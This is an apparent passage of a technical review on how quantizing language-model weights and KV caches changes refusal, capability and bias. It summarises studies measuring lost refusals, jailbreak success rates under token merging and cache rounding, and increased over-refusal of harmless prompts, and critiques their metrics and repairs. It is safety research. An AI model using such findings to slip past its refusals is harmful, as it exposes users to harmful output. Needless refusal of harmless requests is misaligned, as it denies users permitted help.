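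This is a conjecture, because Kaya labelled replies but did not measure margins. The offset also has to be measured in each build, so the formula describes the direction of a shift but does not predict it from the model or the bit width. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) measured margins at the first token of the reply. They found that real 4-bit errors flipped more refusals than would be expected from random noise on the weights, and that the flipped refusals were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

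Kaya's three models have 3 to 4 billion weights and come from two developers, so the results do not show how often 4-bit builds shift or by how much in larger models. They do mean that two audits of the same model could disagree if they used different 4-bit builds.

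## Refusal when the KV cache is quantized

Many programs that run language models can quantize the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation, as well as the weights. Quantizing the cache leaves the weights unchanged, but a model that passed a safety test could still start to behave differently because a user changed this memory setting.

### What the cache holds

For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model compares the current position with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much attention each one gets, then averages their values using those weights. Earlier keys and values never change, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. Each token therefore adds the same amount to the cache, whether the user or the model wrote it.

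Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion weights and 32 layers, and each of its keys and values contains 3,072 numbers. At 16 bits, one token takes

32 layers × 2 lists × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes = 393,216 bytes

or about 0.39 MB. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes 1.6 GB. The weights take about 2.1 GB at 4.5 bits each, so the cache outgrows them after roughly 5,400 tokens. A 4-bit cache would need only 0.4 GB for the same 4,000 tokens. Some models have smaller caches because several attention heads share each key and value. Mistral-Small-24B needs about 0.16 MB per token, less than half as much as Phi, although it has six times as many weights.

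### Eleven models with a rounded cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized only the KV cache. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts: 840 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, 450 XSTest prompts, 541 instruction-following tasks and 63 prompts of their own. A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of 200 replies.

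Xu and colleagues mainly measure the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They present this as a loss of safety that a quality check would miss.

However, like Li and colleagues' erosion rate, the measure counts lost refusals but not gained ones. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests with the original cache and 322 with the 4-bit one. It lost 50 refusals, so it must also have gained 44. At 3 bits it lost 56 and gained 58. New refusals therefore offset most of the losses at 4 bits and all of them at 3 bits.

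The rates in the table include changes in both directions. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest. Each pair of figures compares the 16-bit cache with the quantized one.

| Model and cache | Perplexity | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 7.2 → 6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0 → 10.0 | 4.8 → 97.2 |
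| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 5.3 → 6.7 | 91.9 → 74.6 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 6.9 → 62.1 | 93.8 → 47.7 | 17.2 → 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 5.5 → 27.4 | 96.9 → 55.8 | 7.2 → 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.4 → 31.0 | 93.1 → 96.3 | 7.6 → 30.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | 7.7 → 11.7 | 99.0 → 98.3 | 16.4 → 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 7.7 → 2,589 | 99.0 → 8.1 | 16.4 → 48.4 |

Yi shows the clearest loss of safety. Its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points on harmful requests and did not rise on harmless ones, while its perplexity rose by only about a quarter.

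Qwen-2.5-7B has the most dramatic figures, but anyone using it would notice that something was wrong. Its perplexity rose enormously, it refused nearly every harmless prompt, and at 6 bits it already passed only 17% of the instruction-following tests, compared with 70% originally. The human ratings don't fit this pattern of general breakdown. Raters were told to count garbled replies as refusals, yet their labels still put the loss of refusals at 90.5%.

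Refusal collapsed in Qwen-2.5-7B when the cache was quantized to 6 bits, in DeepSeek and Phi at 3 bits, and in Llama, Gemma and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen only at 2 bits. At 4 bits, the overall refusal rate on AdvBench changed by less than 3.5 percentage points in ten of the eleven models, and at 8 bits it changed by less than 1 point in all of them.

Those 8-bit figures are for evenly spaced values. The server program vLLM offers 8-bit floating-point caches instead, and Xu and colleagues tried two of them with Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench requests. The model lost 7 of its 99 refusals with one format and 30 with the other, which stores each number less precisely.

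Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. localbench did not test refusal, but in *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* it measured how much a quantized cache in llama.cpp changed the models' predictions, where a score of 0 means no change. With an 8-bit cache, the two Gemma 4 models scored 0.108 and 0.377, while both Qwen 3.6 models stayed below 0.04, so Gemma is the more sensitive family in these newer versions.

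### Channels with very large values

Each entry in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few channels carry much larger numbers than the rest. *KVQuant* (2024) found these outlier channels in both keys and values, with more extreme ones in the keys. *No Token Left Behind* (2024) linked them to large rounding errors. When all channels share one scale, an outlier channel makes the steps coarser for all of them, just as one large weight does for its whole group.

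Suppose one channel runs from −28 to 32 and another from −1 to 1. With a shared scale, the 15 steps of a 4-bit format have to cover a range of 60, so the available values are −28, −24 and so on in steps of 4. Every number in the second channel rounds to 0, and the information in that channel is lost. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of about 0.13.

Xu and colleagues argue that refusal often depends on such ordinary channels, which perplexity barely registers because it reflects the whole representation. They estimate how much of the squared rounding error in the refusal channels would disappear if each channel had its own scale:

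reduction = 1 − (mean of R_s²) / R²

R is the range of the widest channel, and R_s is the range of each channel that matters for refusal. In the example, this gives 1 − 2²/60², or 99.9%. If refusal depends on the outlier channels, R_s is close to R and separate scales hardly help.

Most of the damage comes from rounding the keys. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the keys to 4 bits lost 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only the values lost 0.6%. The damage in that model is concentrated in a few layers, whereas in Mistral-7B rounding any one of 11 layers to 3 bits lost more than 10% of refusals. In a companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to the later stages of training rather than the architecture. This explanation does not easily account for the two Qwen-2.5 models, which presumably had similar training, although one collapsed at 6 bits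 and the other at 2.

### Per-Channel Reduction

The diagnostic that Xu and colleagues propose starts by rounding one layer at a time and counting the lost refusals, which identifies the most sensitive layer. It then rounds that layer in two ways, with one scale for the whole layer and with one per channel. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of the loss that separate scales prevent:

PCR = 1 − (loss with separate scales) / (loss with one scale)

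With a single quantization scale in Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer, the model lost 33 of 48 refusals. With separate scales it lost 15, a reduction of 54.5% (PCR = 1 − 15/33).

The repair depends on PCR and the number of sensitive layers. If PCR is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, the repair is to use a separate scale for every 64 channels. If PCR is below 30%, it is to keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. Cases in between get a mixture of the two. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one GPU and needs no retraining. The repairs slowed Qwen-2.5-7B by less than 1%.

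The table shows the results on AdvBench. The last column is the average storage per number in the cache, assuming each group of 64 numbers has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero-point.

| Model | Repair | Refusals lost (%) | Loss recovered (%) | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 → 1.9 | 97.8 | 4 → 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | groups of 64 | 91.8 → 2.7 | 97.0 | 2 → 2.5 |
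| Mistral-Small-24B | groups of 64 | 46.2 → 2.5 | 94.5 | 2 → 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | groups of 64 | 51.6 → 7.6 | 85.3 | 3 → 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 → 6.9 | 84.2 | 3 → 9.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | groups of 64 | 19.9 → 5.4 | 72.6 | 3 → 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | groups of 64 | 10.2 → 4.2 | 59.0 | 4 → 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | groups of 64 | 15.2 → 7.3 | 52.0 | 4 → 4.5 |

Xu and colleagues report a smaller memory overhead of about 3% for the groups, 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi. But 7% and 47% are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits, and 3% matches the size of the extra scales relative to a 16-bit cache. Relative to the quantized cache, Qwen's repair adds 21% to memory use and the groups add 12% to 25%.

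Phi's repair is not worthwhile because it triples the size of the cache, while a plain 4-bit cache takes less than half the memory of the repaired one and lost only 4.8% of refusals. The repairs of Qwen and Gemma are much more worthwhile. However, these recovery figures count only lost refusals. Qwen's 4-bit cache had damaged the model in general, so its repair probably restored the model's ability to write sensible replies as much as its safety.

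The diagnostic is less reliable than the repairs. Qwen's PCR is 74.2% when measured on AdvBench instead of the researchers' own prompts. The rules would prescribe groups of 64 for that value, but the model still lost 88.2% of its refusals with that group size. For Mistral-7B, PCR estimates from random sets of 20 prompts ranged from 0% to 100%. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, so the rule for that range remains untested.

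Two simpler measures need no diagnosis. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, reduced Qwen's loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and did not increase the loss in any of eight models. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced Mistral-7B's loss at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, perhaps because it widened the decision margins. At 2 bits, the same instruction made four of nine models worse. Xu and colleagues tested the instruction only on harmful requests, so their results would not show any increase in over-refusal.

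### Dropping and merging tokens

A program can also shrink the cache by storing fewer tokens. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, compared three approaches in four 7-billion-parameter chat models: dropping the tokens that receive little attention, merging them into the tokens that are kept, and quantizing the cache. They built jailbreaks from 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the reply the highest harm score.

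Dropping tokens made several kinds of attack fail more often. When Mistral-7B kept only 32 tokens, the success rate of attacks that rewrite a request as part of another task fell from 90% to 30%. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a tenth of its tokens, the rate for one kind of encoded request fell from 92% to 22%. Ma and colleagues explain that these attacks draw attention away from the harmful words, so the program treats those words as unimportant and discards them. The model then fails to help because it has lost the request, not because it has refused it. Part of a long harmless question could be lost in the same way.

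Quantizing the cache to 4 bits usually changed little, but in Qwen2.5-7B the success rate of rewritten requests fell from 78% to 0%. Xu and colleagues found that the same model at 4 bits refused only 10% of harmful requests but nearly all harmless ones. The two studies used different rounding methods, but garbled replies could explain both results, since they can distort both harm scores and refusal labels.

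Merging had the opposite effect on attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful compliance. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted all of them with a full cache but complied with up to 34% with merging. Vicuna's rate rose from 50% to as much as 74%, while Mistral's and Qwen's barely changed. Dropping or quantizing tokens left Llama's rate at 0%. Merging in only the first two layers was enough to produce the full 34%, and merging in the first layer alone produced 6%. The merged tokens blend many unrelated values, and the activations for harmful prompts drift away from the refusal direction.

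Ma and colleagues' remedy, Safe-CAM, makes each attention head less likely to merge the more it has already merged:

P = P₀ / (1 + 0.1 · n)

P₀ is the original probability of merging, and n is the number of merges that head has made. After 10 merges the probability is half the original, and after 90 it is a tenth. Llama's attack success rate returned to 0% with no increase in memory.

Safe-CAM also undid much of the damage that merging did to performance on ordinary tasks. Llama's score on questions about a single long document fell from 20.2 to 0.9 with merging, and Safe-CAM raised it to 18.9. On questions that draw on several documents, Llama scored 31.3 with a full cache, 2.0 with merging and 26.2 with Safe-CAM. For Mistral, the gains over plain merging were small. Dropping tokens without merging is the obvious alternative, since it never caused this safety problem in Llama, but Ma and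 colleagues did not include it in their comparison on long documents.

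## Which abilities of a tuned model quantization damages most

A quantized model that still refuses harmful requests may have become worse at useful tasks, and an average over several benchmarks can hide which abilities declined. In Kurt's smallest 3-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B, the school mathematics score fell by more than twice as many points as the average. The losses are even more uneven in harder mathematics, long inputs and tool use.

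### Mathematics

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models on school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the models answered correctly at 16 bits and with 4-bit weights.

| Model | GSM8K: 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ | MATH: 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
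| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.6 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.4 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.2 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 43.7 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 69.8%, is relative. It comes from the smallest Qwen model, which lost 16.7 points on MATH when quantized with GPTQ. The two largest models lost less than 2 points on GSM8K but about 3 to 5 on MATH, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would underestimate the damage. With SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, no model lost more than half a point on MATH.

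The reported relative drops of 100% on AIME, a harder competition, mean little. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 3.3% to zero, which is apparently a loss of three correct answers, since all the AIME scores are multiples of 1/90.

Five language models located the first mistake in each wrong solution, and people settled the models' disagreements. Quantization mostly added poorly chosen methods and calculation errors, and added fewer misunderstandings of the problem. The mistakes tended to come early and carry through to the answer. Longer solutions also have more steps that can go wrong. If rounding spoiled 1% of steps, it would spoil about 3% of 3-step solutions and 18% of 20-step solutions.

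Other 4-bit results are milder. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports an average loss of only 1.4 points for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. That figure is for the best of several methods and averages several benchmarks, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses of 12.5 points with GPTQ and 18.1 with AWQ were on MATH alone.

The choice of calibration data can also make quantization damage some abilities more than others. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), which covers very low precisions, changing the mix of calibration texts moved question-answering scores by 2.7 points and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 21 points.

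### Long inputs

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, gave five models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Two tests required finding facts hidden in a long text, a third required judging claims about whole books, and the other two required long answers. Across the five tests, the two 8-bit methods lowered scores by between 0.2 and 0.8 points on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9.

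The NF4 average is a poor guide to any particular model. Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on the multilingual retrieval test and 32 overall, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6 points on the same test with the same method. If the overall figures cover the same tests and weight the five models equally, the other four lost less than 1 point on average. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama gained 0.6 points overall, so the 70B model's larger size did not prevent its loss.

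Losses grew with the length of the input, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens for the worst 4-bit method. They were also larger outside English. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in other widely used languages, while no 4-bit method lowered them by more than 4.6 points in English.

With 8-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points on the claims about books, much more than the 8-bit average, although its retrieval scores did not fall in the same way.

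One loss resembles over-refusal. When Mekala and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for short biographies, the share of replies with no checkable claim rose from 29% at 16 bits to 52% with NF4. The factuality score counts such a reply as zero, so a low score can mean that the model made false claims or that it made no checkable ones.

### Reasoning at 2 bits

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) quantized the weights of two such models to 2 bits with GPTQ and allowed each up to 32,000 tokens per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 16 and 2 bits.

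| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 94.8 → 94.4 | 94.3 → 85.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.8 → 93.3 | 96.1 → 52.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.0 → 65.0 | 92.4 → 17.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.2 → 42.9 | 59.1 → 17.2 |

At 16 bits, the two models are almost equally good at both kinds of mathematics. Only quantization separates them.

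Many of the failed traces repeat themselves. Some loop before reaching any answer, while others reach one, often correct, and then keep checking and restating it until they run out of tokens. In the eight combinations of model and test where the 2-bit model remained partly useful but unstable, the average trace grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The 2-bit models write 1.6 to 3 times as many tokens per second as the originals, yet on these tests they took over four times as long to finish.

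Alimaskina and colleagues tried stopping a trace when it began to loop. Their program returns the answer if the trace already contains one, and otherwise starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. But across the worst cases, including this one, the method ran only 1.09 times as fast as the 16-bit model alone. The method also requires a device that can run the 16-bit model, which rules out most phones.

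Another 2-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-32B did far worse. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 28.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that weak could hardly solve 93% of school mathematics problems, so the method and bit width alone do not determine the result.

### Tool use

An agent that uses tools can make many mistakes and still reach a correct result. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on τ²-bench, in which a model handles customer-service requests by calling software tools while another model plays the customer. The effect was largest for Gemma-4-31B with 4-bit AWQ weights on telecom requests.

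| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations resolved (%) | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Calls to a tool the agent does not have (%) | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations ended by too many errors (of 456) | 5 | 46 |

The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model recovered from failures equally often at both precisions. Jang and colleagues rescored the existing logs as if only two failures were allowed, and the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores widened from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They did not rerun the test with the stricter limit, but the rescored results better indicate what would happen where a wrong call cannot be undone.

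The 16-bit model sometimes called tools it did not have, and quantization to 4 bits made this mistake more frequent. Of the 4-bit model's 1,646 such calls, all but three named a tool that the 16-bit model had also wrongly called. Nearly all of these tools exist but belong to the customer, such as the one that switches a phone's airplane mode on or off. This pattern would follow if rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close.

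Qwen-3.6-27B rarely called missing tools at either precision, doing so 0.4% of the time at 16 bits and 0.5% at 4 bits. A model that often calls missing tools at 16 bits does not necessarily get worse at 4 bits, however. A second Gemma model rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, which could be chance. In all, Jang and colleagues found a significant increase in two of ten combinations of model and type of request, and one of them was small (0.3% to 1.2%).

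When a prompt restated the available tools after each failed call, the damaged 4-bit model's calls to missing tools fell to 2.9%. Its score rose to 71.3%, above the original model's score without the prompt.

### Social bias

Average scores can miss changes in social bias, because some replies become more biased and others less. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized versions of ten chat models on 13 sets of questions. The highest rate of switching between biased and unbiased replies was 21%, in conversations labelled by Llama Guard 3, a classifier that exaggerated the changes on some of the other free-text tests. On two multiple-choice tests that need no classifier, 13% to 14% of answers changed without a significant change in the overall score.

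The measured effect on particular groups depends on which models are averaged. BBQ, one of the multiple-choice tests, includes questions that the given information cannot settle, so choosing a person from a stereotyped group counts as biased. Across all models, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 for men. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B alone, it fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men.

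The largest fall was 14.1 points, for short people, in a 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B. The largest rise was 18.6 points, for men, in a 4-bit round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The paper mistakenly describes this as a spread within one model. Both figures are also extremes picked from many builds and groups, so they exaggerate what a typical user would see.

Quantization precision mattered more than model size. The overall bias measures changed significantly in about 2% of cases with 8-bit round-to-nearest quantization and in 9% to 13% with the 4-bit methods. The largest models were no more stable than the smallest.

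### Model size and training data

For general language ability, small models do lose more. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured this with GPTQ on more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion weights and had seen up to 206 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the formula

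ΔL = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

where ΔL is the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights and P is the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training data raises the damage by 44%, and halving the number of weights raises it by 17%. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it almost five times as large.

One proposed explanation is that the weights change a lot early in training, so a model at that stage tolerates small errors. Later, the weights move only in tiny steps, and the model improves by relying on their exact values. Rounding can then push a weight well outside the range in which it had settled. A small model reaches this later stage with less data because it has fewer weights in which to store what it learns.

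Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the role of training data. Towards the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply once the rate fell. The researchers also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the rate had fallen, these models all suffered similar damage, however much data they had seen.

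Both accounts imply that a model becomes fragile as it settles into precise values. They disagree about whether more data must make this worse. The experiments with a controlled learning rate provide the better evidence, and they suggest that it doesn't have to. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reduced the damage by using higher learning rates or by averaging several checkpoints.

The formula also extrapolates badly. For a model with 8 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of recent models when Ouyang and colleagues wrote, it predicts that 4-bit quantization raises loss by about 0.3. Zheng and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of the base version of Qwen3-8B from 6.99 to 7.22, an increase in loss of only 0.03. Ouyang and colleagues found that the same kind of formula fits Llama and Qwen models with different constants, so the trend may hold even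 where the predicted values are wrong.

Qwen3 looks fragile when quantized to 3 bits. With AWQ, the perplexity of its 8-billion-weight base model on web text rose from 10.4 to 23.8, while that of the older Llama-3-8B rose only from 9.2 to 11.6. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's more thorough training left it with less redundancy, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

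### What safety tuning costs at low precision

All these losses compare a tuned model with its own quantized copy. They do not reveal whether safety tuning made the model easier to damage. For that, it helps to define the capability cost of safety tuning at a given precision *p*:

cost(p) = score without safety tuning(p) − score with safety tuning(p)

To measure how much tuning lowers a score, the tuned and untuned models have to be at the same precision. The change in this drop between 16 and 4 bits equals the tuned model's drop from quantization minus the untuned model's. Calculating it takes four scores, one for each model at each precision, as three hypothetical cases show.

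| Hypothetical case | Untuned, 16-bit | Tuned, 16-bit | Untuned, 4-bit | Tuned, 4-bit | Cost at 16 bits | Cost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 60 | 58 | 53 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 52 | 53 | 2 | −1 |

The tuned model loses 7 points in every case. In case A, safety tuning has made the model more fragile. In B it has made no difference, and in C the tuned model loses fewer points than the untuned one. Telling these cases apart requires quantizing the untuned model too. Testing both models only at 4 bits would show the tuned model 5 points behind in case A, but not that 2 of those points were there before quantization.

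No published study appears to have made these four measurements for safety tuning alone. The nearest data come from Zheng and colleagues, who quantized Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which covers all the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. The difference between their MMLU scores is the number of points lost to post-training as a whole.

| Qwen3 model | 16-bit | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ |
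|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 8B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 14B | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −4.0 |

With 4-bit GPTQ, the gap in scores hardly changed in the four larger models, as in case B. With AWQ, it grew in some models and shrank in others. The 3-bit results for the two smallest models mean little, because all their scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so any gap could hardly appear.

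The result also depends on the test. On six common-sense and reading tests, the drop in score for the 4-billion-weight model grew from 0.5 to 1.7 points with 4-bit GPTQ, but it stayed at 3.3 points on MMLU.

Two other comparisons give some support to case C. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) covers LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On mathematics and programming, 3-bit GPTQ and AWQ lowered the chat version's performance by about 5% and the base version's by as much as 10%. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the damage from 3-bit GPTQ in SmolLM3 after each stage of post-training. The damage rose sharply after a stage that taught general reasoning, then fell after training on example replies and again after preference training. Developers usually teach refusal in those last two stages, but they also teach many other things in them.

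*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares base and chat models in the same 4-bit format, but it measures how varied their answers are, not how capable the models are. A refusal-ablated model cannot substitute for the untuned model either, because it had the same tuning and then lost a direction that other abilities may depend on. A clean test would train two copies of one base model on the same data, except that one copy would get no refusal examples, and then quantize both with the same method and calibration texts.

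## Q-resafe: repairing a model after it has been quantized

A developer whose quantized model no longer refuses some harmful requests can switch to another build or try to repair the one they have. Q-resafe repairs the quantized model by retraining part of it, using answers from the full-precision original as a guide. In *Q-resafe* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues first audited four quantization methods to show that such a repair was needed. They report far larger safety losses than either Prasad and Pal or Kaya found, but some of their comparisons mix different test conditions.

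### The audit

The audit covers Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 4 and 8 bits. Of the four methods, only AWQ involves no fine-tuning. AQLM fine-tunes the model after quantizing it. LLM-QAT and QLoRA are both forms of quantization-aware training, but LLM-QAT adjusts all the weights and QLoRA adjusts only its adapters. For the three methods that need training examples, Chen and colleagues tried a harmless set from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and two sets designed to weaken safety.

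The Q-resafe paper measured safety as the attack success rate on AdvBench requests. It measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the results with the harmless examples, listing the 4-bit figure before the 8-bit one.

| Model and method | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
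|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 0.3 | 6.65 | 71.4 |
| AWQ | 42.4 / 39.1 | 6.51 / 6.58 | 68.4 / 69.4 |
| AQLM | 18.5 / 17.1 | 6.40 / 6.56 | 66.4 / 69.2 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 / 15.1 | 6.71 / 6.75 | 66.5 / 67.3 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 / 41.7 | 6.40 / 6.55 | 63.9 / 69.5 |
| Gemma, original | 9.2 | 6.25 | 66.5 |
| AWQ | 17.9 / 17.7 | 6.14 / 6.18 | 65.4 / 65.9 |
| AQLM | 25.3 / 23.7 | 6.12 / 6.23 | 61.8 / 63.4 |
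| LLM-QAT | 20.7 / 18.4 | 6.28 / 6.39 | 62.9 / 64.9 |
| QLoRA | 39.4 / 37.1 | 6.15 / 6.27 | 59.1 / 62.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that every quantization method makes the models less safe, and that quantization-aware training generally preserves more safety than post-training quantization when the examples are harmless. MT-Bench scores barely changed, but AlpacaEval scores fell by more than 7 points in the worst cases.

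### AWQ under matched sampling

The AWQ figures come from a different test. AWQ has no training examples to vary, so Chen and colleagues varied how the model picks its next token. They changed the temperature, the top-k setting (the model chooses among only the k most likely tokens) and the top-p setting (it chooses among the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p). The original Llama's 0.3% is its rate under ordinary settings, so it is the wrong baseline for AWQ's 42.4%.

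In their text, Chen and colleagues say AWQ raises Llama's attack success rate from 29.8% to 42.4%. This comparison is also mismatched, because the 29.8% is for the original model at a temperature of 0.95 and the 42.4% is for the 4-bit AWQ build at a top-p of 0.7. Their full results allow a like-for-like comparison for Llama.

| Setting | Original (%) | AWQ, 4-bit (%) | AWQ, 8-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
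| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 35.5 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 29.2 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 35.9 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 39.1 |

At 4 bits, AWQ adds 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points, depending on the setting, with an average of 11.8. For Gemma the average is 6.2 points. These losses are substantial, but far smaller than the 42 points that the first table seems to show for Llama.

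It is also odd that the original Llama fulfils 25.1% of the requests at a top-p of 0.7. Chen and colleagues give its default as 0.6, and such a small change could hardly raise the rate from 0.3%. The way they selected replies is a likelier reason. They describe generating 49 replies to each request under different settings and having GPT-4 pick the highest-scoring one. If that means the most harmful reply, the figures measure what a persistent attacker could obtain, not how the model usually answers.

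In a separate comparison of bit widths, AWQ has a much lower rate for Llama, 17.4% at 4 bits and 10.5% at 8. Chen and colleagues do not state the sampling settings, but the figures for the other methods are the ones from ordinary sampling. If AWQ's figures also come from ordinary sampling, it is about as safe as AQLM and LLM-QAT at 4 bits. There would then be little evidence that quantization-aware training preserves more safety, especially as QLoRA, one of the two methods in that category, did worst.

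The 8-bit results are hard to attribute to rounding. An 8-bit format has 255 steps and a 4-bit format has 15, so the rounding errors should be about 17 times smaller at 8 bits. But AWQ's average loss for Llama under matched sampling is 10.0 points at 8 bits, almost as large as at 4 bits, and for Gemma the two losses are nearly identical. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no detectable shift in refusal. Something that both AWQ builds share, such as the program or the prompt format, may account for much of the loss, as it may have in Kadadekar's audit.

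### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without any quantization, so the control for the other three methods should be the 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same examples. Chen and colleagues provide this control for the datasets designed to weaken safety. The table gives attack success rates after training on 10 or 100 openly harmful examples, with 4-bit builds in the last three columns.

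| Model and examples | 16-bit (%) | AQLM (%) | LLM-QAT (%) | QLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 10 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama-2, 100 | 80.3 | 81.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Gemma, 10 | 42.3 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Gemma, 100 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 75.9 | 70.9 |

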